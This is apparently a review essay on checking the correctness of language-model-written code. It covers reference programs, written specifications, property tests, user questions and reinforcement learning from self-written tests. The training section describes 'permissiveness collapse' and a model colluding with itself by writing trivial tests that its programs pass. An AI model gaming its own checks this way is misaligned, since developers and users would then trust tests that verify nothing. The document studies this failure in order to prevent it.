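A port that matches the original program's outputs also reproduces the mistakes in them. If the shop's old checkout system contains the faulty `total > 50`, a faithful port will also charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50. That is correct if the shop wants to keep its existing behaviour. If the shop wants to follow its written rule instead, a correct port will fail a test for that order whose expected output came from the old system.

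A model can create the same kind of invalid test by copying faulty code, but here the error comes from a program that people trust. A developer may therefore be more likely to change the port than to question the test.

An improvement can look like a failure. One of Bun's tests expected an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. The first Rust release also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. A check that required identical behaviour in every case would have counted all those fixes as errors.

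Comparing a reference with other accepted solutions can reveal some of its mistakes, but not those that they all share.

### When the reference or the check is too permissive

A reference program is too permissive if it returns an ordinary value for an illegal input. For example, if `second_largest` returns 5 for `[5]`, the result doesn't show that the test is invalid. If the program raised an error instead, the test generator could discard the input. SAGA helps by checking its own inputs, but a model writes those checks from the problem description and could misread the input limits.

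The comparison can also be too permissive, even if the reference is correct. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests for 200 existing programs, including the video tool FFmpeg. The agent ran each program on varied inputs and turned the program's behaviour into assertions. Some assertions were too weak because they checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, or looked for a few characters that could appear in many different outputs.

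An automatic check flagged such tests, and the agent revised them. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that a dummy program could pass or that the original program didn't pass consistently. The remaining 248,853 tests execute an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original programs, according to *SpecFirst* (2026).

### Tasks with several valid outputs

Some tasks allow more than one correct output. Suppose a function has to return any two numbers from a list that add up to a target:

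```python
assert pair_with_sum([1, 4, 6, 9], 10) == (1, 9)
```

The reference returned `(1, 9)`, but `(4, 6)` is equally correct. A program that returns `(4, 6)` fails because the test accepts only the reference's output, even though neither the program nor the reference contains an error.

ProgramBench avoids much of this problem by defining the task as reproducing the original program. The model being tested can run that program to find out which of several reasonable outputs the tests require. Yang and colleagues also looked for tests that depended on incidental details, such as the number of decimal places in a result. They found five programs where this could plausibly happen, but none of the tests for those programs checked such details.

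For an ordinary task, the author can add a rule that leaves only one valid output. If the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 10, for example, the rule could be to return the pair with the smallest first number. Without such a rule, the test has to check that both numbers come from the list and add up to 10, instead of comparing them with the reference program's answer.

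## When a written specification or a general property supplies the check

The check for `pair_with_sum` comes from the task's rule, so writing it doesn't require a trusted program. A written rule can also supply ordinary expected outputs, as long as the tester can read it.

### The same tester with and without the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much such rules help. They wrote small Python tasks, each with a ticket (a short request in plain language) and a list of about five rules. One task is `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which forces a number into a range. Its rules include raising an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`, which the ticket doesn't mention. One model's answer was:

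```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

This works for ordinary ranges, but `clamp(5, 10, 0)` returns 10 instead of raising an error.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A code model writes a program from the ticket alone.
2. A tester, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests without seeing the program. It either gets the rules and writes one test for each, or writes the same number of tests from the ticket alone.
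3. The code model repairs its program using descriptions of the tests that failed.
4. A hidden, handwritten test suite that covers more than the rules judges the final program.

In the main comparison, two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight tasks, and 30 of the programs were wrong.

| What the tester received | Wrong programs caught (of 30) | Final programs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tester | – | 38 |
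| Ticket | 0 | 38 |
| Ticket, twice as many tests | 3 | 42 |
| Ticket and a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 60 |
| Ticket and rules | 30 | 100 |

Haeri and Ghelichi then added a third, larger code model and gave the tests in the fourth row an extra round of repair. The final scores were 62% without the rules and 100% with them, a gain of 38 percentage points for each of the three code models. The gain was 28 points when OpenAI models filled every role and 19 points when Google models did. The rules helped on nine of the 18 tasks of this kind and made no difference on the other nine.

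The format of the rules mattered little. The tester caught 27 of the 30 wrong programs when it got the rules as a single paragraph of prose, but only two when it got no rules and had to list the behaviours it would test before writing the tests.

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote six further tasks whose edge cases come from published standards and common library conventions, such as the formats for internet addresses and book numbers. Tests written with the rules caught 100% of the wrong programs, compared with 32% for tests written without them. Without the rules, pooling two sets of tests per task raised the share caught to 52%, but pooling eight sets raised it no further. The tests kept covering the same obvious cases and never included others, such as an internet address with a leading zero.

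### Wrong guesses about edge cases

A tester without the rules also has to guess what should happen in edge cases, and a wrong guess can make a correct program fail. On three other tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while those written with the rules never did. All of these rejections came from one input to a function that turns a number into an Excel column name. All three sets of tests written without the rules expected `excel_column(0)` to raise an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string.

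Eight tasks based on Python's standard library provide stronger evidence, because Haeri and Ghelichi didn't write the reference functions. The tickets left out details and used neutral names so that the models couldn't simply recall the originals.

| Tests | Wrong programs rejected (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 83 | 68 |
| With rules | 100 | 0 |

A failure on the tests without rules was therefore poor evidence that a program was wrong.

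A wrong guess can also misdirect repair. One task was to write a duration as text, leaving out any unit that is zero, so an hour is "1h". The tester without the rules expected "1h 0m 0s", and none of the programs for this task ended up correct, whereas all of them did when the tester had the rules.

### What the rules told the tester

For most of the wrong programs in this study, the code model had not misread the ticket. The ticket for `clamp`, for example, has no requirement to raise an error when the limits are reversed. The tester with the rules had information that the code model lacked, and its failing tests passed that information on.

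Haeri and Ghelichi deny that the gain is just leaked information. They call the tester without rules "equally-informed" because its prompt also asks for invalid inputs and edge cases, but that tester isn't told what the program should do with them. They also point out that the hidden suite covers more than the rules, and that the tests written with rules missed three of 12 wrong programs on four new tasks. In one, the rule required a size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which already raised an error, but not −1, where the fault was. So the rules didn't reveal the whole hidden suite, but they still contained information that the ticket lacked.

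Their other experiments fit this explanation. In one, Sonnet 4.6 derived a list of rules from each ticket, so the lists added no outside information. Tests based on these lists caught 47% of the wrong programs, compared with 100% for tests based on the handwritten rules. When the prompt stressed error conditions, the tests caught all the wrong programs but rejected correct ones in a third of checks, because the model had invented some of the conditions.

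In another experiment, the rules restated the public descriptions of 24 HumanEval problems, which the code models had already read. The advantage disappeared. Tests with the rules caught 13 of 22 wrong programs, and tests without them caught 14. Haeri and Ghelichi attribute this to the type of bug, since clearly described algorithmic problems mostly produce ordinary logic errors. But the rules also added no new information, which would explain the result equally well. On Haeri and Ghelichi's own eight algorithmic tasks, all 45 valid programs were correct, so the tests had nothing to catch.

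The study therefore shows that extra information is valuable, but gives little evidence about what happens when the code model and the tester misread the same text. If a rule for `second_largest` were only "return the second-largest number", both could still count duplicates separately when the author meant distinct values. The code model never saw the rules in any version of the experiment, so it is also unclear how many bugs would have remained if it had read them first.

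The size of the gain also depends on the setup. Without the rules, Sonnet 4.6 caught 18 of the 30 wrong programs through one interface and all 30 when Haeri and Ghelichi ran it through another.

Rules protect the tester against copying errors from code. Without the rules, it caught seven of 24 wrong programs, and none when it could also see the wrong program. With the rules, it caught all 24 in both cases. But the rules have to be complete and correct. Removing those about invalid inputs cut the number of wrong programs caught from 30 to six. Adding a rule that described the buggy behavior as correct left 15 of 87 tests with a wrong expected result.

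### Checks that don't need the exact output

Some checks don't require knowing the correct output. The simplest is an implicit oracle, which catches crashes and type errors. A stronger check uses a property, a statement about the output that must hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, a generator produces many inputs and an oracle checks the property on each. Hypothesis, a Python library for this, tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

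For a function that sorts whole numbers, one property is that the output is in ascending order. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out that a sorting program can drop elements and still satisfy it. Here is one that does:

```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

`set` removes duplicates, so the program wrongly returns `[1, 2, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. Its output is always in ascending order, so a test that checks only the order will never expose the fault, however many inputs it tries. The test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only one output for each input satisfies both properties, so together they completely specify the task.

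Li, Liu and colleagues warn in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that model-written properties tend to be weak and give a false sense of security.

Another kind of check uses an inverse function. If `encode` scrambles a text and `decode` restores it, then `decode(encode(text))` should return the original text. Suppose the task is to move each letter three places along the alphabet, but a model mistakenly writes both functions with a shift of four. The check still passes for every text. A trusted decoder from another source would expose the error.

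A metamorphic relation connects the outputs of two runs. For example, a sine program should return the same value for *x* and π − *x*, because sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). Suppose the program should take angles in radians but treats them as degrees. It returns about 0.017 for *x* = 1 and about 0.037 for π − 1, so the test exposes the mistake without anyone looking up a sine. A program that returns twice the sine also satisfies the relation, but checking that every output is between −1 and 1 can catch that error.

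### What property tests find in practice

Naziri and colleagues studied Agentic-PBT, a prompt that directs a coding agent to write and run property tests. They applied it to ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. Of the tests that Claude Opus 5 wrote, 78% checked a property stated in the program's documentation.

One test checked cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting with Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line program based on the manual to calculate when a job should run, and found that cronie's listing included a run at midnight on a Monday.

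The researchers filed 180 bug reports based on the agent's tests, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response. But only nine of the 30 raw failures that the researchers sampled were real bugs, compared with four of 30 for an older tool that doesn't run its own tests.

Property tests can also find errors in a reference solution. Holloway, Wang and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* that 2.8% to 15.3% of model-written programs that passed a benchmark's unit tests failed a model-written property test. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

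### Misreading the property

A model that writes a property still has to interpret the task. For `sort_array`, it might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in either ascending or descending order. Both the correct program and the one based on a misreading satisfy this property. A property that distinguishes them must specify when each order applies, and the model can also misread the phrase about the first and last values when it writes that condition.

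Haeri and Ghelichi also tried property-based tests written from the ticket without the rules. These caught 28 of the 30 wrong programs, while ordinary tests caught 18. But two of the 15 sets of properties also rejected the reference solution, because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII". The task author's rules forbid only invalid characters, so the correct output is 4, though a stricter parser would also be reasonable.

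He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, argue that properties can break what they call a "cycle of self-deception", because checking an answer is easier than producing one. They gave 100 LiveCodeBench problems to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It solved 63, but for 87 it wrote a property that separated right solutions from wrong ones. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 and wrote such a property for 26.

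This is good evidence that properties help when the algorithm is the hard part. It is weaker evidence about misreadings, because contest problems are described precisely, and checking an answer is no easier if the model has misunderstood the question.

PGS, the repair method that He and colleagues built on this idea, also relies on the public examples in each problem. Property-based feedback raised the share of solved problems by only 1.3 points, from 67.2% to 68.5%. Discarding the properties that contradicted the public examples added another 3.1 points. *DeCon* (2025) uses examples in a similar way to find bad tests. With a few input-output examples for each problem, its generated postconditions detected more than 64% of the incorrect model-written assertions for HumanEval.

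### Judging an output against the description

A model can also judge a program's actual output instead of predicting the right one. In Tambon and Papadakis's method, the model receives the task description, an input and the output, but not the code. One of their examples is a program that names the wrong winner of a coin game. The model followed the program's logic and accepted the program when it had the code, but without the code it identified the other player as the correct winner.

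The method generates inputs for up to three scenarios per task and accepts a program if the model approves enough of the outputs. The table compares this method with asking a model to read the code and reason step by step. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 is no better than chance. CoCoClaNeL is a set of human-written contest programs.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, reading code | LiveCodeBench, judging outputs | CoCoClaNeL, reading code | CoCoClaNeL, judging outputs |
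|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral Small | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Judging outputs did better in every case, but the verdicts on CoCoClaNeL were still unreliable. Tambon and Papadakis chose the 80% approval threshold because it worked best on these same datasets, so the comparison probably overstates the method's advantage a little. The method also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. It discards inputs that crash the program, so it can miss the bugs that cause those crashes.

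*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) checks Java code against its documentation. EvoSuite first records the program's current outputs as assertions, and a language model then judges whether each assertion agrees with the documentation. To apply a metamorphic relation to the model itself, METAMON also has it judge the opposite assertion, for which the verdict should be reversed.

On 9,482 tests, half of which recorded wrong behaviour, the method found 48% of the wrong ones, and 72% of its warnings were right. In a project where only 5% of tests recorded wrong behaviour, about 12% of its warnings would be right if the model made mistakes at the same rates.

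### How well programmers judge assertions

The person who wants the program can settle what the task means, but a model can't do that by rereading the description. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests detected more faults when their expected outputs came from a written specification, but that people still had to check those outputs. Checking them only helps if people can recognise a wrong expected output.

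Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a model, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. About two-thirds were professional developers. The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

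In one task, a function returned the unique elements that two lists have in common. The incorrect postcondition kept duplicates from the first list, so for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it required `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Only 10% of participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct postcondition for the same function.

Participants accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones, so a programmer's approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. It multiplies the odds by about 1.45. If half the postconditions were correct to begin with, about 59% of the approved ones would be correct.

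Adding a comment that explained the postcondition didn't improve accuracy. When comments left out part of the postcondition's requirements, people were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment.

Participants in the study had to assume that the function was correct, so they compared the postcondition with somebody else's code and description rather than with what they wanted themselves, as they would in ordinary work. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers left out trivial ones. For these reasons, the results don't show how many wrong assertions from current models would get past a reviewer.

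### Asking the user about one example

A postcondition makes a claim about every input. A single example is easier to judge, and TiCoder, a system by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, uses examples to ask users what they meant. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes several programs and tests from the user's description.
2. An interpreter runs every program on every test.
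3. TiCoder shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user says whether a correct program should pass or fail the test, or that the task doesn't define the answer.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the user's answer, then asks about another test if necessary.

In one TiCoder example, the task is to recognise "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The tool prompts the user to say whether `"aa_bb_cc"` should match. The user says no, because they want exactly two sequences, and TiCoder discards the programs that accept that string.

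One answer like this from the user can resolve the `sort_array` matrix in which two programs and two tests followed each reading. No calculation could show which pair of programs was correct, but each test separates the two pairs, so the user's answer about any one test leaves only the pair they want.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program among several suggestions or say that none was correct. Each did three tasks, one under each condition:

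| What the participant did first | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; saw all five programs | 40 |
| Said whether two tests should pass or fail | 84 |
| Supplied the expected outputs for two tests | 64 |

Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. Supplying an output seems to be harder than judging one. In a task to find the smallest missing number, counting from 0, everyone who saw the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]` with the answer 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 0 and half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

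Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two benchmarks with a reference solution answering in place of the user. Within five questions, the share of tasks whose top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. That gain assumes a user who never makes a mistake. A wrong answer removes every correct program from the list, so they recommend letting users skip a question.

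TiCoder looks for questions on which the candidate programs disagree. If every program implements the same misreading, they all pass the tests based on it and fail the tests based on the intended reading, so TiCoder ranks both kinds of test last. The user may never see the question that would reveal the misreading.

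## Training models on tests they wrote themselves

Asking a user settles what one task means, but training changes the model itself, so a wrong test can also affect how the model handles later tasks.

In reinforcement learning from test results, a model writes several programs for a task, an interpreter runs them on a set of tests, and each program gets a reward based on the results. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write ones like the rest. It usually subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every program gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

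The tests used in training usually come from people or from a reference solution. Good tests are scarce, and weak ones let wrong programs earn a reward. A model that writes its own tests can produce as many as training needs, but the reward then depends on expected outputs that nobody has checked.

### Three cases with the same reward

The simplest reward for a program is the share of the model's own tests that it passes. For `sort_array`, three very different combinations get the maximum reward of 1:

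| Program | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the first entry to the last | The seven-entry list comes back in descending order | 1 |
| Adds up the whole list | The seven-entry list comes back in ascending order | 1 |
| Either of these | `sort_array([5]) == [5]` | 1 |

Comparing programs within a group can also make a misreading more common. Suppose the model writes ten programs and ten tests, misreads the task the same way in six of the programs and six of the tests, and each test passes only the programs that share its reading. Programs with the misreading pass six tests and get 0.6, while correct ones get 0.4. The average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is about 0.098, so the adjusted rewards are +0.82 for the programs with the misreading and −1.22 for the correct ones. Training therefore makes correct programs less likely, although the model wrote them 40% of the time.

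If the model had misread the task in only four of the ten cases, training would have favoured the correct reading. CodeT also picks the more common reading, but training makes it even more common, until all the model's programs follow it.

In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter version of this reward, in which a program gets 1 if it passes all of the model's own tests and 0 otherwise. They trained each of three small models twice, once with a fixed set of tests and once with new tests at every step. Average scores on four coding benchmarks fell in all six cases, by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points. They suggest that the programs improved while the tests stayed weak, so the tests could no longer detect plausible but wrong programs. Shared misreadings would also lower the scores, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

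### Shared errors and easy tests

A shared misreading exists before training, though training can make it more common. Training itself can also produce easy tests. If the model is rewarded whenever programs pass its tests, the safest test is one that every program passes, so the model learns to write more tests like that. Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call this "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*.

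A related worry is that a model that writes both programs and tests will collude with itself. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that if the model sees its own code when it writes tests, it will write trivial ones, because the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. This is plausible, but their experiments don't demonstrate it, since their single-model system hides the code from the model when it writes tests. The argument also depends on how the rewards are combined. If the training procedure compares tests only with other tests, a weak test still scores lower than a harder one.

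Researchers can discourage easy tests by rewarding tests that some programs pass and others fail. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it doesn't help when a test and some of the programs share a misreading. The mistaken test for the seven-entry list already separates the programs, but the wrong ones pass it.

### CURE: trusted tests without reference programs

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests without reference solutions. It does use the trusted tests that came with the 4,500 contest problems in its training set. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, so the model's own tests never affect that reward.

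CURE counts a program as correct if it passes every trusted test. It then rewards each model-written test by two rules:

- If all the correct programs pass the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

A trivial test gets zero because no wrong program fails it.

These rules come from an analysis of pass counting. As before, *p* is the share of valid tests, and *b* and *w* are a wrong program's chances of passing a valid or an invalid one. Over many tests, a correct program's lead over a wrong one, in passes per test, averages

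μ = *p*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*w*

This is positive under exactly the condition that Hu and colleagues derived for pass counting to help. CURE's reward estimates μ for each test, so the model learns to write tests that make pass counting more reliable. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that pass counting can still fail when a problem is ambiguous, like `sort_array`, or has only two possible outputs.

Training two general-purpose models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, raised the share of valid tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks. A test counted as valid in these final scores if a reference solution passed it. The share of correct programs rose by 5.3 points when the model wrote one program per problem, and by 9.0 points when pass counting was used to choose one of 16. Hu and colleagues report that CoSPlay, which leaves the model unchanged, matched or beat the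 trained 7B CURE model.

A CURE-trained tester can also replace trusted tests when training another model. A 14B model improved about as much with tests from CURE's 4B model as with trusted tests. The 14B model's training used no trusted answers directly, but the 4B model had learned from trusted answers how to write tests.

### Code-A1: a coder and a tester with opposing goals

Code-A1 trains two separate models, a coder and a tester. The coder gets a higher reward for passing more tests, and the tester gets a higher reward for writing tests that the coder's program fails. Because the models have opposing rewards, Wang, Yan and colleagues let the tester see the program and target its weaknesses.

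Code-A1 runs each training task's reference solution on every test input. A test is valid only if the call runs without error, doesn't duplicate another call in the same suite and has an expected output that matches the reference's output. If only the expected output is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the test. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that were valid as written, and the other half on how hard they are for the coder.

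Letting the tester see the code is much less risky than usual here, because the reference corrects any error the tester copies from the code before that error can affect the coder. Seeing the code also seems to help, since hiding it lowered the 1.5B coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.00%.

In one example, the coder had to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. Its program passed the dataset's tests and the tester's early ones. Later in training, the tester wrote a test with the list `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` and a target of 0, and the program returned the same triplet twice.

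Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests the coder has failed. It continues to test the coder on them and removes each one once the coder passes it reliably. Without the Mistake Book, the 1.5B coder's average score was 55.78%.

The table shows average scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The single-model system used the same reference solutions but hid the code from the tester.

| Model size | Before training (%) | Dataset's tests (%) | Single model in both roles (%) | Code-A1 (%) |
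|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but never by more than about one point over the dataset's own tests.

The tester's expected outputs made little difference to the coder's performance. When the tester supplied only inputs, the 1.5B coder averaged 56.59%, almost the same as with the full method. Even after training, the testers' expected outputs were often wrong, and only 27% to 37% of their tests were valid on a separate test-writing benchmark. Most of what the coder learned about correct behaviour therefore came from the reference solutions, and Wang, Yan and colleagues list the need for them as a limitation.

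Those references may not all reflect human intentions either. The training tasks come from KodCode, which its creators describe as a synthetic dataset, so models may have written some of the solutions.

### CoVer: rewarding tests for information

Nunez and Najafirad's system, CoVer, trains one model to write both programs and tests, and also uses a set of trusted tests. It rewards each program according to the share of trusted tests the program passes. It rewards each model-written test according to how much we can infer about those shares from which programs pass it.

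CoVer measures how informative a test is using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A test that every program passes provides no information. A test that only the worst programs pass is informative but misleading, so CoVer gives a reward only if passing the test goes along with higher scores on the trusted tests.

Scoring programs by the share of trusted tests they pass, rather than as correct or wrong, matters early in training. Under correct-or-wrong scoring, if no program passes every trusted test, all of them count as wrong and no test can distinguish them.

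Suppose four programs pass 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% of the trusted tests. The rewards for four possible tests under CoVer and CURE are:

| Programs that pass the test | CoVer reward (bits) | CURE reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 75% | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 0% | 0 | −2 |
| 75% and 50% | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, CoVer gives the maximum reward to a test that is probably invalid, since it rejects the only program that passes every trusted test. This happens because all four programs have different scores, so any test that half of them pass provides one bit of information, and the programs that pass this one happen to have a slightly higher average score. With 16 programs, as in the actual training, several usually share a score and the problem should be smaller. But CoVer never requires a correct program to pass the test. Its filter for "invalid" tests removes only those that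 can't be parsed or have an empty input or output.

CoVer also removes duplicate tests before calculating rewards. The model writes 32 tests per problem, and CoVer keeps 16, favoring those with different inputs and different patterns of passes. Using all 32 instead lowered the 7B model's average score on five benchmarks from 35.94% to 34.27%.

| Training of the 7B model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
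| None | 30.18 |
| Programs only, rewarded by trusted tests | 33.51 |
| Tests rewarded if all correct programs pass them | 33.91 |
| Information reward with programs marked only correct or wrong | 34.75 |
| Full CoVer | 35.94 |

More than half of the total gain (3.3 of 5.8 points) came from training on the trusted tests alone. Learning to write tests added another 2.4 points. The simple reward, which trivial tests can satisfy, added only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between two runs of the full method.

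Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without trusted tests to future work. They say it would have to deal with permissiveness collapse and "coordinated hallucinations across the coder and verifier roles", which would include shared misreadings.

### ZeroCoder: training on agreement

ZeroCoder can train without any trusted answers. At each step, the model writes eight programs and eight tests for a problem, and an interpreter fills in the pass matrix. A selection rule, such as pass counting, CodeT or B⁴, then picks a consensus set. A program gets a reward of 1 if it is in the set and 0 otherwise.

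To reward the tests, ZeroCoder picks one program at random from the set. A test gets 1 if that program passes it. It also gets a bonus for the share of "mutants" (slightly altered copies of the program) that fail it. The weight of this bonus rises from 1 to 1.5 during training.

The bonus discourages trivial tests, which no mutant fails. Removing it from the best version of ZeroCoder lowered the 7B model's average coding score from 42.2% to 35.3%. But the mutants are altered copies of a program that may be wrong. Suppose the chosen program is `delivery_fee` with the faulty condition `total > 50`. A mutation tool may change `>` to `>=`, which corrects the program. The invalid test `delivery_fee(50) == 5` passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one, so it gets both the reward for agreement and a bonus.

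Before training, ZeroCoder also filters out problems whose pass matrix has a rank below 2. Rank is the number of independent patterns in the rows. If the model misreads a task every time and all its programs pass all its tests, the matrix has rank 1 and ZeroCoder drops the problem, so training on it neither reinforces nor corrects the misreading. The `sort_array` matrix in which half the programs and half the tests follow each reading has rank 2, so ZeroCoder keeps that problem.

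Despite these risks, the results were good. The table shows average scores on four coding benchmarks. The ranges cover four fixed selection rules.

| Model | Before training (%) | No trusted answers (%) | Ten labelled problems, recalibrated (%) | Trusted answers throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 18.8–20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
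| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 35.1–39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Agreement can therefore be a useful training signal, at least on programming problems with precise descriptions, where ordinary bugs are probably more common than misreadings of the problem. The training may also have used some human answers indirectly, because the model could have copied the outputs of worked examples into its tests. The prompt tells the model not to test its program directly on the sample inputs, which suggests that many problem descriptions contain such examples.

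The version with ten labelled problems uses a selection rule called DyB⁴. Each labelled problem has a reference solution and trusted tests. Before every training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems, and DyB⁴ tries 80 settings of B⁴'s priors, the same 80 that Cai examined. It keeps the setting whose chosen programs most often pass the trusted tests. This takes 2% of the training time.

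The ten problems also served as ordinary training examples with trusted rewards. When the 7B model trained on the same examples with fixed selection rules, it scored only 35.0% to 37.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from recalibration. But the scores may be noisy, because one fixed setting of B⁴ scored 39.8% without the ten problems and 37.1% with them.

Ten labelled problems can show how far to trust a large consensus set in general, but not what the author of another problem meant.

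### What happens to a misread test

Suppose a model writes the misread test for the seven-entry list, and its programs for `sort_array` include both readings. Suppose also that any trusted tests distinguish the two readings. The four systems then treat the test differently:

| System | What makes a test valid during training | What happens to the misread test |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Every program that passes all the trusted tests also passes it | It gets a negative reward |
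| Code-A1 | It runs on the reference solution and predicts the output | The reference's output replaces the expected output |
| CoVer | It parses and has an input and an expected output | It gets no reward if the programs that fail it score higher on the trusted tests |
| ZeroCoder | A program from the consensus set passes it | It gets the reward for agreement if the misread programs form the consensus set |

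Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, use an even weaker standard when they train a model to predict how useful a test is without running it. They label a test correct if it runs in the existing project without runtime or syntax errors. Rewarding tests for that label could favour tests that agree with the project's current behaviour, including its faults.

CURE and CoVer also depend on the trusted tests including inputs for which the two readings give different results. If those tests use only lists of one or two entries, CURE counts the program based on the misreading as correct. A valid test for the seven-entry list would then fail that program, and could get a negative reward as a result. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) concludes that outside feedback "corrects only what it can contradict and what the filter lets through".

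### Whether training changes false agreement

None of these studies tracks, from the start of training to the end, how often wrong programs pass invalid tests, though CURE comes closest. After 100 training steps, a wrong program passed an invalid test 9.1% of the time with CURE's reward and 14.7% of the time with a reward for any test that all the correct programs passed. The choice of reward therefore affected the rate, but Wang, Yang and colleagues give no figure for the model before training, so it isn't clear whether either reward raised or lowered it. The percentages also include cases where the program and test contain different errors that happen to give the same output.

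Fan and colleagues tracked a related quantity over time, the share of programs in the consensus set that failed the official tests. With fixed selection rules, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose as the model changed, which they call "selector drift". It stayed lower with DyB⁴. A rise means more of the rewards went to wrong programs, but either shared errors or weak tests can cause this.

The accuracy of the tests didn't always improve either. On LiveCodeBench, 84.4% of the 7B model's tests were valid before training. After training without trusted answers, 91.3% were valid with CodeT as the selection rule, but between 68.4% and 75.2% with the other three rules. The tests from those three versions detected about three times as many planted faults as before, so the model had become better at writing demanding tests but got more of the expected outputs wrong.

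### When the program itself is the question

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid the oracle problem by asking a different question. A model proposes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The same model then practises three kinds of task:

- predicting the output from the program and the input
- finding an input that produces a given output
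- writing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs

When the question is what a program returns, the interpreter's output is correct by definition, as long as the program is deterministic. Suppose the model proposes the version of `sort_array` that adds up the whole list, with the seven-entry list as input. The right answer is the list in ascending order. This program would be wrong for the original task, but the question is only about what it does, so there is no plain-language request to misread.

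The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two out of eight attempts, for example, the proposer gets 0.75. This rule gives the proposer no reward for trivial tasks, without needing mutants or trusted tests.

This training used no human-written tasks or answers. It raised the overall scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, so practice at reasoning about code also helped with problems that don't involve running programs.

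### What this training can teach about a request

Predicting outputs is useful practice for writing tests, because a model that can trace a program accurately should make fewer calculation errors when it works out an expected output. Training on agreement can also reduce careless bugs and encourage the model to test edge cases. These skills help when the model has understood the request.

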